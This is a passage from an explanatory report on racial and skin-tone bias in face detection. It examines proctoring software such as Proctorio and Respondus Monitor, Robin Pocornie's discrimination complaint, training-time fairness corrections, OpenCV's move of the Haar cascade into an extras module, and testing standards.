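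The proof assumes that testers measure the first stage on the people who ought to succeed at the end. Bower and colleagues call this assumption "a bit troublesome", because whoever runs the first stage may judge people by another standard. For example, a candidate who would be good at the job can still write a bad CV. Similarly, a face detection benchmark may measure recall on all the faces in a set of web photographs. The detector at a border kiosk has to find travellers standing in front of the camera, so equal recall on the benchmark doesn't guarantee equal recall at the kiosk.

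Developers must likewise test the recognition stage on the faces that the detector passes to it, because a test on portraits with hand-drawn boxes doesn't measure how it performs on the detector's output. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020) describes the work of Bower and colleagues as mainly about sequences of decisions that do not adapt, but stages of facial analysis often adapt to one another. Developers may train a recognition model on the output of a particular detector, so replacing the detector can change how the model performs.

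Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, use a stricter idea of fairness that applies to individuals. People who are similar for the purpose of a task should have similar chances, so for any two people $u$ and $v$,

$$|p_u-p_v|\le D(u,v)$$

where $p$ is each person's chance of a good result and $D$ measures how much they differ in ways that matter. The paper proves that for any such task with a meaningful measure of difference, there are classifiers that satisfy this rule separately but break it together. These are proofs that the problem can occur. They cannot show that it does occur in a given kiosk, or how large it is.

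One of the proofs concerns tasks that compete for the same person, such as showing a job advertisement and showing a grocery advertisement when a web page has space for only one. If the grocer outbids the employer more often for women, women will see fewer job advertisements even though the employer treats everyone alike. Faces compete in a similar way when a camera keeps only the highest-scoring face in each picture. If the detector finds two groups equally often but gives one of them lower scores, the camera will more often discard that group's faces and keep a passer-by's face or one on a poster.

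Another proof concerns people who need to succeed only once, such as students who apply to several colleges. The same applies to a camera that takes several pictures, or software that tries a second detector when the first fails. If two people have chances of 20% and 30% on each try, two independent tries raise these to 36% and 51%, and the gap grows from 10 points to 15. If they start at 80% and 90%, two tries raise these to 96% and 99%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 3. Dwork and Ilvento show that when everyone already has at least an even chance, the result stays fair after adding another fair classifier that also gives everyone at least an even chance. Most detectors find well over half of the faces at a kiosk, so extra attempts should usually narrow the gap there. But the calculation assumes independent attempts, and a detector that misses a dark face in front of a bright wall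 is likely to miss it again a second later.

Average recall for a group can mislead for a related reason. Dwork and Ilvento describe two groups with the same average chance of success, 75%. In one group, everybody has a 75% chance. In the other, half the people always succeed and the rest succeed half the time. A detector with these success rates would look perfectly fair in a test with one picture per person. If the kiosk takes two pictures and needs to find the face in at least one, it succeeds for 93.8% of the uniform group and 87.5% of the mixed one. If it needs to find the face in both, the order reverses, with 56.3% for the uniform group and 62.5% for the mixed one. A detector with the same recall for both groups can therefore put either at a disadvantage, depending on how the rest of the system uses its output.

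## What happened when exam software relied on face detection?

Remote exam monitoring software, often called proctoring software, can affect a student just by failing to detect their face, even if it does no further analysis. Many universities bought this software during the Covid-19 pandemic, when students took exams at home. If it finds no face in the webcam picture, it may keep the student out of the exam or mark that part of the recording for an instructor to check.

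In the most detailed study of real exams, students with darker skin received about five times as many of these marks, called flags, as students with lighter skin. But when a Black student in Amsterdam complained of discrimination, the Dutch human rights institute concluded that her difficulties came from her glasses and internet connection.

### From a missed face to an instructor's screen

Students who use Proctorio, one of the best-known products, have to pass a webcam check before they see the questions, and they have to log in again if they lose access during the exam. Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws* explains that a chat with a support agent opens automatically when a student fails the check. Even if the agent solves the problem quickly, the student may start the exam late and upset.

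Respondus Monitor, which Klum and Smetters helped develop, flags the recording's timeline when it has found no face for a certain time. It also gives each recording a priority score of low, medium or high, and puts those with high scores at the top of the instructor's list. Instructors can let the software warn students on screen that their face is missing, which interrupts their work.

The companies stress that people make the decisions. In a letter responding to US senators, Proctorio (2021) wrote that its customers' instructors and administrators judge exam integrity, using evidence they can review. Proctorio's chief executive, Mike Olsen, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* that the tools flag suspicious behaviour but do not identify cheaters.

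Human review protects students from automatic punishment, but it comes too late for someone who cannot get into the exam. It can also treat groups unequally even when reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose 2% of students in each of two groups cheat, and flags are unrelated to cheating. If flags lead instructors to watch the recordings of 40% of group B but only 15% of group A, they will catch 0.8% of group B and 0.3% of group A. Every accusation is correct, but students in group B are nearly three times as likely to face one.

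### A test on FairFace

Proctorio once said it had heard of "fewer than five" cases in which race had caused trouble with its software. Lucy Satheesan, a software researcher and a student at a college that used Proctorio, doubted this. She examined the company's Chrome extension and found face-detection files with the same names as files in OpenCV, the free library. According to Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces*, the extension's models gave the same results as OpenCV's on the same faces. A security researcher whom Motherboard consulted repeated her analysis and confirmed it.

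In 2021 Satheesan published tests of the models on nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, a racially balanced dataset that Kärkkäinen and Joo built from Flickr photographs.

| Group in FairFace | Pictures in which the models found no face |
|---|---|
| Black | 57% |
| Middle Eastern | 41% |
| White | 40% |
| East Asian | 37% |
| Southeast Asian or Indian | 35% |
| Latino | 33% |

The odds of a miss were twice as high for Black faces as for white ones. If FairFace's seven racial groups were about equal in size, each had about 1,570 pictures and a margin of error of about 2.5 points. In that case, chance could explain the difference between white and Middle Eastern faces, but not the 17-point difference between Black and white faces or the 7-point difference between white and Latino faces.

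The groups' miss rates do not simply follow skin tone. The models missed fewer Southeast Asian and Indian faces than white ones, although many Southeast Asian and Indian people presumably have darker skin. The groups' pictures may differ in pose, headwear or sharpness, and the published percentages do not separate these effects. Dark skin might also matter mainly when a face falls below some level of contrast, which would affect Black people most, but this is a guess that nobody has tested on these pictures.

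The models also missed many faces in every group, even though another detector had already found every face in FairFace. In the kiosk trial, OpenCV's cascade for frontal faces missed only about 8% of people. A student at a laptop looks more like a person at a kiosk than like someone in a holiday photograph, so Satheesan's 57% probably far overstates how often the models would miss a Black student during an exam.

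In *Setting the Record Straight* (2023), Proctorio objects mainly to the test's pictures, pointing out that FairFace includes children, cartoons, photographs of photographs, side views and people hiding their faces, and that none of the pictures came from a webcam. The company also quotes a description of the test as "a flawed blog post" and attributes the phrase to Satheesan and a co-author.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the percentages as failure rates in exams. But it would explain why the models missed so many more Black faces than white ones only if the unsuitable pictures were much more common among the Black faces. A tester could partly check this by using FairFace's age labels to remove the children.

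More realistic pictures would not necessarily shrink the relative gap. In the kiosk trial, the cascade's predicted miss rate was nearly 90 times as high for the darkest skin as for the lightest, compared with a ratio of 1.4 between Black and white faces in Satheesan's test. When faces are hard to detect in the pictures, a detector misses many in every group, which can reduce the ratio between the groups' miss rates.

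Proctorio also objects that outsiders tested the wrong files. In a companion post, also called *Setting the Record Straight* (2023), the company says that it chose OpenCV ten years earlier and still uses its Haar features, but has trained its own models on webcam pictures balanced by perceived gender, skin tone and age. It accepts that OpenCV's default models "might have bias in them". It distributes those models with its own to compare the two, and says that some of the files outsiders found were outdated or decoys.

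This may be true of the software in 2023, but it does not show which models the software used to make decisions during exams in 2021. When Motherboard asked at the time whether the product used OpenCV's models, a spokesperson sent a link to a page of software licences. Proctorio could settle the matter by publishing miss rates for each group from the models it used in those exams.

One university had already cited the trouble that students of colour had with Proctorio among its reasons for not renewing the company's contract, according to The Verge's *Students of color are getting flagged to their teachers* (2021). In October 2023 the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws ran its own test, and the software again detected Black faces worst, according to VPN Guide's *RTL News* (2023). Three academics who saw the results agreed. Proctorio again objected that none of the pictures came from a webcam, so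 the second test did little to settle the disagreement over the first.

### Flags in four university courses

In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of unrealistic pictures by studying real exams. They collected the reports that Respondus Monitor gave instructors on one exam from each of 357 students in four large science courses at the University of Louisville, Kentucky, in autumn 2020.

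A researcher rated each student's skin tone on a six-step scale, using the photograph taken at the start of the exam. A second researcher rated 40 of the photographs and gave the same rating only 47% of the time. Their ratings were nearly always within one step of each other, so the team merged the six steps into three groups.

| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium skin (187) | Lighter skin (129) |
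|---|---|---|---|
| Flags of all kinds | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| Flags for "missing from frame" | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of the exam with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| Share of the exam under a flag | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |

Students with darker skin had 4.88 more flags than those with lighter skin. Flags for being missing from the frame, the type that depends most directly on face detection, accounted for 3.96 of that difference, or about four fifths.

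The gap between the groups also widened from detection to flagging. The software failed to find a face for 22% of the exam in the darker group and 8% in the lighter group, a ratio of nearly three. For time under a flag, the ratio was nearly five. One possible reason is that the software ignores brief detection failures, so it may never flag a student whose face is lost for a moment but will flag one whose face stays undetected in a poorly lit room. But flagged time also includes other events, so the figures cannot confirm this explanation.

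The results by race were similar but less marked. Black students were flagged for an average of 2.80 minutes and white students for 0.85 minutes. Neither the number nor the length of flags differed significantly between the other racial groups. The group with darker skin was also significantly more likely to receive a medium or high priority score, although 82% of all students received a low one.

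The darker group had only 41 students, so a few extreme recordings could raise its average considerably. The researchers still found the differences using rank-based tests, which limit the influence of such recordings. The direction of the difference is therefore more certain than its fivefold size.

Yoder-Himes and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women in flags or priority scores. They report that the software detected men's faces slightly less often, but weighting their subgroup averages by the number of students gives a detection rate of about 88% for both sexes. They conclude that women with the darkest skin fared worst. Among students with the darkest skin, the software detected the faces of the 24 women for 78% of the exam and those of the 17 men for 81%. With so few students, this is weak evidence that dark-skinned women had more trouble than dark-skinned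 men.

### Could the students' behaviour explain the flags?

Students who leave the room or look down at notes should receive more flags, whatever their skin tone. To check whether such behavior differed between groups, the Louisville team watched the 298 recordings that were still available. They saw possible cheating in 12, none by a Black student, and found no significant difference in cheating, noise or how many students covered their faces or left the picture.

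For this check, the team recorded only whether a student had ever been out of the picture, not how often, so the groups could still have differed in how often students moved away. The researchers had no evidence that they did.

Students with darker and medium skin were slightly more likely to have light from behind or from the side, which makes a face harder to detect. The team found no overall link between the position of the light and the number of flags, so it doubts that lighting explains the whole gap. Internet interruptions were also slightly more common among students with darker skin, but they were rare.

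The flags were a poor guide to cheating. Of the 12 students whom the reviewers suspected, 8 had a low priority score, so an instructor who watched only the medium- and high-priority recordings would have missed those 8. Twelve students are too few to estimate how well the score works in general.

The study examined the software's reports but did not record what instructors did with them. According to university records, instructors who formally reported cheating never used the software as their main evidence, and used it as supporting evidence in only three cases. Some instructors told the researchers informally that they relied on the reports more heavily and seldom passed cases to the university. Extra flags could plausibly have caused further harm, but the study measured only the extra scrutiny.

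### Respondus's test of its own software

Klum and Smetters ran Respondus Monitor on the 45,186 videos in Casual Conversations, a dataset anyone can download. In 2022 the software flagged 126 of them because a face seemed to be missing for a significant time. Respondus staff watched these clips and excluded those in which the person really was missing or the picture was too blurred. That left 92 wrong flags, or 0.2% of the videos.

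In normal light, no skin type had a higher rate of wrong flags than all the others. In dark rooms, the rate was significantly higher for people with the darkest of the six skin types. Klum and Smetters found no significant difference between men and women. The oldest group, aged 78 to 87, had a significantly higher rate, but this came from a single error in 135 videos.

The company repeated the analysis in 2025 and found 18 wrong flags, or 12 after controlling for poor lighting. It concluded that fairness had become "a footnote rather than a headline". The software clearly made fewer errors on these videos, but a large drop in the total does not show that the remaining errors fall equally across skin types. The company acknowledges that 18 errors are too few to compare six skin types.

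The rate of 0.2% also sounds smaller than it would be in an exam, because it is a rate per video. If each clip lasts one minute, 92 wrong flags in 45,186 clips amount to

$$60\times\frac{92}{45{,}186}\approx0.12$$

per hour of recording, or about one for every eight one-hour exams. With 18 errors, the figure falls to one in about 40. Real errors would probably cluster, with a few badly lit students receiving several flags each.

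This test counted only failures long enough to trigger a flag, so it missed the shorter gaps that lower a student's detection percentage. It also used people talking to a camera, who have less reason than students to lean on their hands or look down, as Klum and Smetters acknowledge. Their results and the Louisville results can both be correct, because the Louisville figures come from an earlier version of the software and include flags for students who really had moved out of the picture.

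Respondus employees also decided which flags were wrong. The company published the frames so that others could check these decisions, which Proctorio has not done with its audits. But Respondus did not search the other 45,060 videos for failures too short to produce a flag. A researcher would examine those failures to see whether the detector itself performed differently across groups.

### When law exams also check identity

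Some exam software also checks whether the detected face belongs to the right student. In *Watching the watchers*, Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) studied four products used by over 93% of leading US law schools and by every state bar that held remote exams. The most common, Examplify, compares the student with an earlier photograph before the exam and can repeat the check during it. The researchers reverse-engineered Examplify and found that it used face-api.js, a free face recognition library, with its publicly available models.

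They tested those models on existing photo collections. On average, the models wrongly rejected 11.47% of pictures of the right person. The results by race varied between collections.

| Collection | Black people wrongly rejected | White people wrongly rejected | Asian people wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II | 0.57% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| LFWA+ | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| VGGFace2 | 20% | 13% | 14% |

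Only VGGFace2 shows a large disadvantage for Black people. These figures measure recognition, so they cannot confirm or contradict the results on Proctorio and Respondus Monitor. But they show that a student whose face the software finds may still fail the recognition check that follows. Burgess and colleagues recommend avoiding automated recognition in exams, or at least having several people from different backgrounds review its decisions.

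### Robin Pocornie's complaint

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, took her exams through Proctorio in the 2020–21 academic year. She said that she regularly saw the messages "face not found" and "room too dark", that the software logged her out several times, and that she had to sit with a lamp shining in her face. The university denied that the software discriminated. With support from the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch campaign group, she took her complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

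Erasmus Magazine's *Anti cheating software could be racist says human rights institute* (2022) explains that the Institute's opinions are not binding and that it cannot impose fines or award damages. In an interim opinion in December 2022, the Institute found that Pocornie had presented enough facts to presume discrimination, and gave the university ten weeks to prove that it had not discriminated. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) reports that this was the first time anyone had established such a presumption in a complaint about an algorithm.

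Pocornie could not examine the software, so the Institute relied on rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union that allow a person in that position to use more general evidence. Research showed that face detection tends to work less well for people with darker skin, and both sides agreed that the software had inconvenienced her. The university's answer at this stage was weak because it cited an outside firm's study that nobody else could read and log data that did not properly compare Pocornie with other students.

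The university then submitted a statistical report by one of its own professors. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom analysed the report for the Racism and Technology Center and argued that it did not prove the software was free of discrimination (Bits of Freedom, *Monthly update on human rights & tech*, 2023).

On 17 October 2023 the Institute ruled that the university had not discriminated by using the software. It accepted that Pocornie had experienced no more problems than other students, and that a slow check before one exam and a restart during it had other causes, "such as a poor internet connection or wearing glasses". According to Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023), the Institute added that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations.

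The Institute also declined to blame the university for not testing the software in advance, because the pandemic had forced the university to act quickly and it had relied on Proctorio's information. Nani Jansen Reventlow, a human rights lawyer, strongly disagreed in *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies* (2023) and argued that the university had a duty to investigate before it bought the product. The need to act quickly is a better excuse for not testing the software in the first weeks of the pandemic than over a whole academic year.

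Pocornie won on another point, the seven months the university had taken to deal with her complaint. The Institute attributed this delay to racial discrimination, according to Ad Valvas' *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’*. The university's statement, VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), mentions only a lack of "sufficient care". The university apologised to her, promised to review its complaints procedure and said it would reconsider remote exams.

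Proctorio later ended its contract with the university after a dispute that began with the company's software. In *Our Commitment to Our Principles*, Olsen gave the university's careless handling of the complaint as the reason.

### What evidence would have settled it?

According to Proctorio, Pocornie logged in to 15 exams and passed the check within a minute each time, except once when it took two minutes. She or the support agent concluded in the chat that her glasses were the problem, and she passed the check after adjusting or removing them.

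Those logs are evidence against large delays at the start of her exams, but they reveal little about whether the software was biased. Suppose it delays 5% of logins by students with lighter skin and 10% of those by students with darker skin. The chance of exactly one delay in 15 exams is

$$15\times0.05\times0.95^{14}=37\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad15\times0.10\times0.90^{14}=34\%$$

A record like hers is almost equally likely at either rate, so it cannot show which one applied to her.

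The lamp makes the logs harder to interpret. If Pocornie had it on during those exams, the logs show how quickly the software found her face under extra light. Fast logins don't rule out part of her complaint, which was that she needed the lamp when her white fellow students did not.

Glasses do not rule out skin colour as a cause either. In Cook and colleagues' model of System B, glasses raise the predicted failure rate to only about 3% for the lightest-skinned volunteer, but to nearly 40% for the darkest. Someone with skin as dark as the latter's might pass after taking their glasses off and conclude that the glasses were the whole problem. Proctorio is a different product, so these numbers do not apply to Pocornie, but glasses and skin colour could have combined in the same way in that case.

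Even good evidence of a gap between groups may leave an individual case open. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the miss rates for lighter and darker skin under otherwise equal conditions, the share of misses in the darker group that would not have happened at the lower rate is

$$\frac{m_B-m_A}{m_B}$$

In Satheesan's test, the difference between the miss rates for Black and white faces was 30% of the rate for Black faces, or (57 − 40) / 57. The same calculation gives 99% for the cascade's predicted miss rates for the darkest and lightest skin in the kiosk trial. If darker skin never makes a face easier to find, these are also the chances that skin colour made the difference when a darker-skinned face was missed. To decide whether it probably did in a student's case, a tribunal would need to know which figure was closer to the truth for Proctorio's software and the student's webcam.

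The university could have estimated the gap by grouping many students' logins by skin tone and comparing the groups. Having a reasonable chance of telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes about 430 independent logins in each group. The university instead compared Pocornie with the average student, which cannot reveal such a gap because the average combines both groups.

To investigate her case, someone would have needed the 2020–21 version of the software and her original webcam recordings. Running the software on the recordings would have shown when the detector lost her face and its confidence score just before. The investigator could then have seated people with different skin tones in the same room, at the same webcam, with and without the glasses and the lamp.

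Such evidence is lost when students graduate or leave, because the software then deletes their recordings. The Louisville team had already lost access to the recordings of 59 of its 357 students. Proctorio says that external auditors have checked its algorithm since 2019 and found no measurable bias. It offers their reports to current and prospective customers, a group that does not include students who want to challenge a flag, and it refused to show the report to RTL Nieuws.

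## What narrows the gaps, and is finding more faces always fairer?

In published tests, replacing an old detector with a better one has narrowed the gaps between groups more than any method of correcting a detector during training. Better lighting, a lower confidence threshold and a second detector can also help, but researchers have rarely measured how much they help each group. A narrower gap is not always good for the people concerned. Travellers at a border gate want the camera to detect them, but people on a street that police are watching may prefer to go undetected.

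### Five ways to correct a detector during training

Yang and colleagues tried five correction methods on the small and large versions of RetinaFace. A detector learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures its errors on the training pictures:

$$L=L_{cls}+L_{reg}$$

$L_{cls}$ grows when the detector is wrong about whether a box holds a face, and $L_{reg}$ grows when a box fits badly.

The simplest method makes errors on faces from rare groups count for more. It multiplies the loss on face $i$ by a weight

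$$w_i=\frac{\min P(g,a,s)}{P(g_i,a_i,s_i)}$$

where $P$ is the share of training faces with a given combination of gender, age group and skin tone. If the rarest combination supplies 1% of the faces and a common one 20%, a face from the rarest gets a weight of 1 and a face from the common one 0.05. Both combinations then count equally in total. Weighting can't add variety, so it struggles when a group has very few faces.

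Two adversarial methods try to remove information about a person's group from the network's features, the numbers with which it describes each candidate face. Both add a classifier that guesses the group from these features. One method, the confusion loss, adds the term

$$L_{adv}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{k\in D}-\log c_k(f(t_i))$$

to the detector's loss. Here $f(t_i)$ stands for the features of candidate $i$, $D$ is the set of groups, and $c_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives to group $k$. With two groups, the term has its lowest value, 0.69, when the classifier gives each a probability of 50%. It rises to 1.20 when the classifier gives one of them 90%. The network can therefore reduce its loss by producing features that reveal nothing about the group.

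The other adversarial method, gradient reversal, alternates between two steps. The classifier first learns to guess the group as well as it can. The rest of the network then learns to reduce

$$L_{reg}+L_{cls}-\alpha L_{adv}$$

where $L_{adv}$ is now the classifier's error. The minus sign rewards features that make the classifier fail, and $\alpha$ sets how much that counts compared with finding faces. (The paper's formula for the classifier's error lacks a minus sign, but its description makes the intention clear.)

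Removing information about a group can also remove something useful. Yang and colleagues give the example of glasses, which may be associated with age but can also help a detector to find a face. They designed two methods to avoid this problem. Attribute-orthogonal detection keeps all the features but discourages the detector and the group classifier from relying on the same ones. It adds the term

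$$L_{ortho}=\frac{\lVert\theta_{det}\cdot\theta_{cls}\rVert_1}{\lVert\theta_{det}\rVert_2\,\lVert\theta_{cls}\rVert_2}$$

where $\theta_{det}$ and $\theta_{cls}$ are the weights that the detector and the classifier give to the features. If each is a single list of numbers, the term measures how far the two lists point in the same direction. Weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 0, and weights of (1, 0) and (1, 1) give 0.71.

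Attribute-attended learning uses the guess about the group. The network turns it into a multiplier for each feature and applies these multipliers before deciding whether the box holds a face, so it can rely on different features for old and young faces. A product using this method would have to estimate the gender, age and skin tone of everyone in view just to find their faces. This would weaken the usual argument that detection reveals nothing about a person.

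The table gives the results in percentage points. Disparity is the standard deviation of recall between groups, averaged over gender, age and skin tone.

| Method | Disparity, small version | Recall, small version | Disparity, large version | Recall, large version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.47 | 65.19 | 1.19 | 70.89 |
| Weighting | 1.41 | 65.28 | 1.11 | 70.88 |
| Confusion loss | 1.39 | 65.20 | 1.04 | 71.26 |
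| Gradient reversal | 1.43 | 65.46 | 1.01 | 69.75 |
| Attribute-orthogonal | 1.32 | 65.29 | 1.02 | 70.74 |
| Attribute-attended | 1.40 | 64.95 | 1.04 | 70.70 |

Gradient reversal achieved the largest reduction, 15% on the large version, but lowered recall by 1.1 points. The confusion loss achieved nearly as large a reduction on that version and slightly raised recall. On the small version, the attribute-orthogonal method was best, with a 10% reduction and no loss of recall.

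These improvements are small in absolute terms. The attribute-orthogonal method lowered the small version's standard deviation for gender from 1.55 to 1.34, so the gap between men and women shrank from about 3.1 points to 2.7. Using the large version without any correction reduces the disparity by 19% and raises recall by almost 6 points, though it needs more computing power.

The averages also don't show that some disparities grew. Weighting cut the small version's disparity for skin tone from 1.31 to 0.98 but raised its disparity for age from 1.54 to 1.69, which a developer who checked only skin tone would miss. Attribute-attended learning raised the disparity for age by the same amount.

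For most methods, the team trained several versions with different values of $\alpha$ and generally reported one that kept recall within half a point of the original. They mention no separate set of pictures for this choice, so part of the improvement may be luck. Yang and colleagues add that a developer can always reduce disparity by accepting worse detection. For example, when Moussi and colleagues left women out of the training data, the disparity halved because the detector became worse at finding women.

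Training a detector to draw more accurate boxes may also help later stages. Yang and colleagues tested classifiers for 35 facial attributes on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with accurate boxes and with boxes from publicly available detectors. The classifiers were less accurate with the detectors' boxes, and the team reports that bias between men and women increased.

### Correction without labels, and the search for more data

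A more recent method needs no demographic labels. Saad (2025), in *GPU Accelerated Bias Mitigation in Face Detection*, added a variational autoencoder to a standard detector. This network learns to summarise pictures in a few numbers and can indicate which kinds of face are rare in the training data. The program then trained the detector on those faces more often, much as Amini and colleagues had done for a face classifier in 2019.

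On FairFace, the average IoU, which measures how well the predicted boxes fit the true ones, rose by 1.3% for women and 3.8% for men. On CelebA, the improvement ranged from 0.8% for blurred pictures to 5.3% for people with rosy cheeks. The larger improvement for men would narrow the gap only if men's boxes had fitted worse to begin with. Both collections consist of faces that a detector had already found, so they are poorly suited to testing whether the method finds faces that others miss. The ethnicity labels that Moussi and colleagues have added to WIDER FACE would allow a harder test.

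Developers can also collect more varied faces, but that doesn't guarantee equal results. In *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, further training on a balanced set made detectors more accurate without making the results for men and women more equal. *Addressing Bias in Face Detectors Using Decentralised Data Collection with Incentives* (Ahan, Lehmann and Blythman, 2022) proposes that users label pictures, correct the labels and check one another's work so that developers can keep retraining the detector. This could add the faces a detector misses to its training data, if the people it misses want to take part.

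### Should software libraries withdraw the Haar cascade?

Cook and colleagues suggest deprecating older detectors, which means marking them as outdated so that developers stop choosing them. A poor detector that is easy to install will otherwise keep turning up in new products, because beginners tend to use whatever the tutorials use and buyers rarely ask about detection. Switching would take little work, since the same library can run a neural network that missed nobody in the kiosk trial.

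The same paper gives reasons for keeping the old methods. Existing programs depend on them, teachers use them to explain how detection works, researchers need them for comparison, and they are good enough for some uses. Neural networks need a great deal of training data, which can raise copyright and privacy problems, and they can require more computing power. Cook and colleagues recommend deprecating an old method when a more accurate one is available and about as easy to use, but they don't claim that neural networks are always better.

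OpenCV has since done something close to this. In the slides for *The New OpenCV 5*, the organisation's chief executive, Mallick (2025), lists the Haar and HOG detectors among the features that would move to a separate collection of extras, and advises developers to use deep learning instead. OpenCV (2026) announced version 5 on 4 June 2026, and the page *Cascade Classifier for Object Detection* in the new documentation places the cascade in an extra module. The slides present the change as a clean-up of the library and don't mention fairness.

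The cascade works as before for anyone who installs the extras. One package of video effects stopped compiling with version 5, and the patch that fixed it only pointed the program to the cascade's new location. Kiosks that run version 4 will not change unless somebody updates them. The move will probably affect beginners most, since they will find a neural-network detector called YuNet in the main library but no cascade.

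A replacement still needs testing. OpenCV 5 can no longer read the file format of the network that did well in the kiosk trial, so developers must convert that network or choose another, such as YuNet, which the trial did not include.

### Thresholds, second detectors and better light

An operator who can't replace a detector can lower its confidence threshold to find more faces, but the number of false detections per extra face rises steeply. In the test by Viola and Jones, moving from the strict setting to the looser one added roughly one false detection for every two extra faces, while moving from there to the loosest setting added about 27 for each extra face.

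How much false detections matter depends on the product. A kiosk is designed for one person close to the camera, so it can ignore small boxes and keep the largest. False detections are more serious in exam software, because if it accepts a poster on the wall as a face, it won't detect that the student has left the room. A lower threshold also can't recover a face that the Haar cascade rejects at an early stage.

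A second detector can search the pictures in which the first found nothing, as in the tests by Geradts. Total failures fell sharply in those tests, but we can't infer from the total whether every group benefited equally. Suppose the first detector misses 1% of faces in group A and 10% in group B, and the second recovers 80% of the missed faces in group A but only 30% in group B. The miss rates fall to 0.2% and 7%. The gap narrows from 9 percentage points to 6.8, but people in group B go from being 10 times as likely to be missed as people in group A to 35 times as likely. The second detector also adds its own false detections.

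Better pictures may help most, since OpenCV's cascade missed far fewer faces in the volunteers' posed portraits than in their kiosk pictures. The two sets differed in many ways besides lighting, so we can't tell how much better lighting alone would help. An operator could test this by adding a lamp and changing nothing else.

Cook and colleagues point out that a kiosk can ask people to remove glasses and head coverings, but they can't change their skin or age. In their model of System B, taking off glasses lowers the predicted failure rate for the darkest-skinned volunteer from nearly 40% to about 8%. But some people need their glasses to read the screen, and others cover their heads for religious reasons. Fixes like these also leave the work to the user. Robin Pocornie, who complained about her exams in Amsterdam, had to supply the extra light herself. A light built into the kiosk, or a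 camera that adjusts to the person's height, puts the work on the operator instead.

Some faces will go undetected whatever the operator does, so people need another way through. With a staffed desk, a missed face causes a delay instead of a refusal, but the delays are unequal. If a manual check takes two minutes, System B would add an average of 21 seconds per person in the darkest band of skin lightness, where it failed 17.7% of people, and nothing in the lighter band where it failed nobody. Being sent to the desk also singles a traveller out in front of others.

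### What should a test measure and report?

Cook and colleagues recommend trying complete systems on varied volunteers before wide use. Such a trial has to be large. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference between failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people. Telling 1% from 5% takes about 280 people per group, while telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. A trial with several hundred volunteers can therefore expose a detector as bad as the Haar cascade, but it will often overlook smaller gaps.

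The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024) sets out how to plan and report such tests. It covers differences between groups in failures to enrol, failures to acquire, recognition errors and the time people spend using the system, so tests that follow it can also measure the delays that a staffed desk causes.

Testers must state in a written plan beforehand which groups they will compare, how large a difference they are looking for and how many people they need. They should not infer a person's group from the same picture that the system analyses. A distorting lens, for instance, could affect both the group label and the system's result, creating a false link between them. Under this rule, labels such as those for WIDER FACE are a last resort, and testers who use them must document the possible effects.

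For two groups, the standard describes both the difference and the ratio of their error rates. For more than two, one option is to divide the largest error rate by the geometric mean of them all. If three groups have failure rates of 1%, 2% and 8%, the result is

$$\frac{0.08}{\sqrt[3]{0.01\times0.02\times0.08}}\approx3.2$$

This ratio has no value if any group has no failures, as happened with one band of lighter skin at System B.

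The standard doesn't set a limit on how large a difference between groups is acceptable. ISO suggests that regulators or buyers can set one. A buyer who limits only the difference could still end up with a kiosk that fails often for every group, so a contract should also set a maximum failure rate for each group.

The standard doesn't cover software that estimates emotion, gender or age. Exam software that only checks whether a face is present also seems to fall outside it, since the standard concerns biometric recognition. Its introduction mentions disabilities, diseases and injuries as relevant, but the standard doesn't discuss them explicitly. By 2025 ISO had listed the standard for revision, which could allow it to fill some of these gaps.

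The camera or the quality check can also cause a failure to acquire, so a buyer assessing the detector needs a separate figure for it. A useful report would give, for each group, the share of pictures in which the detector found no face, the accuracy of the later stage on the faces found, and the share of all people for whom the whole system worked. Testers already know which pictures the system failed to process, so they could add the first and last of these figures to many existing evaluations without collecting new pictures.

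### When is it better to be missed?

All these remedies assume that people benefit when a camera finds their face. Nabil Hassein, a software developer and organiser in Brooklyn, disputes this for facial recognition in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017). He sympathises with Joy Buolamwini, whose software found her face only when she wore a white mask, and he supports, in the abstract, removing bias from software. But he asks who would benefit from systems that can reliably identify Black people.

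His answer is mainly the police and other parts of the state. He cites Georgetown University research that found half of American adults were in a face recognition database used by law enforcement, and notes that police in Baltimore used the technology to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. He expects police to use such tools against Black people but never to hold officers to account. If so, a system that works better on Black faces does more harm to Black people, and being hard to recognise gives them some temporary protection. He would rather see police use banned, and suggests technologists could develop ways to fool the software.

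Hassein begins with software that fails to detect Black faces and then turns to software that identifies people. These are different tasks, but connecting them is reasonable in the case of police cameras, which can't identify a face they haven't detected.

Later writers have extended the argument to how developers collect data. An essay published by the AI Now Institute describes an effort to collect facial scans from Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta in return for five-dollar gift cards. It warns that gathering more data about people who are already heavily surveilled may help build tools for watching them further. It links this to what Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor calls "predatory inclusion", in which a programme that claims to include people does them more harm than good. Mutale Nkonde has also examined facial recognition alongside the history of surveillance of Black people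 in New York and proposed ways to regulate the technology, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Automated Anti-Blackness* (2020).

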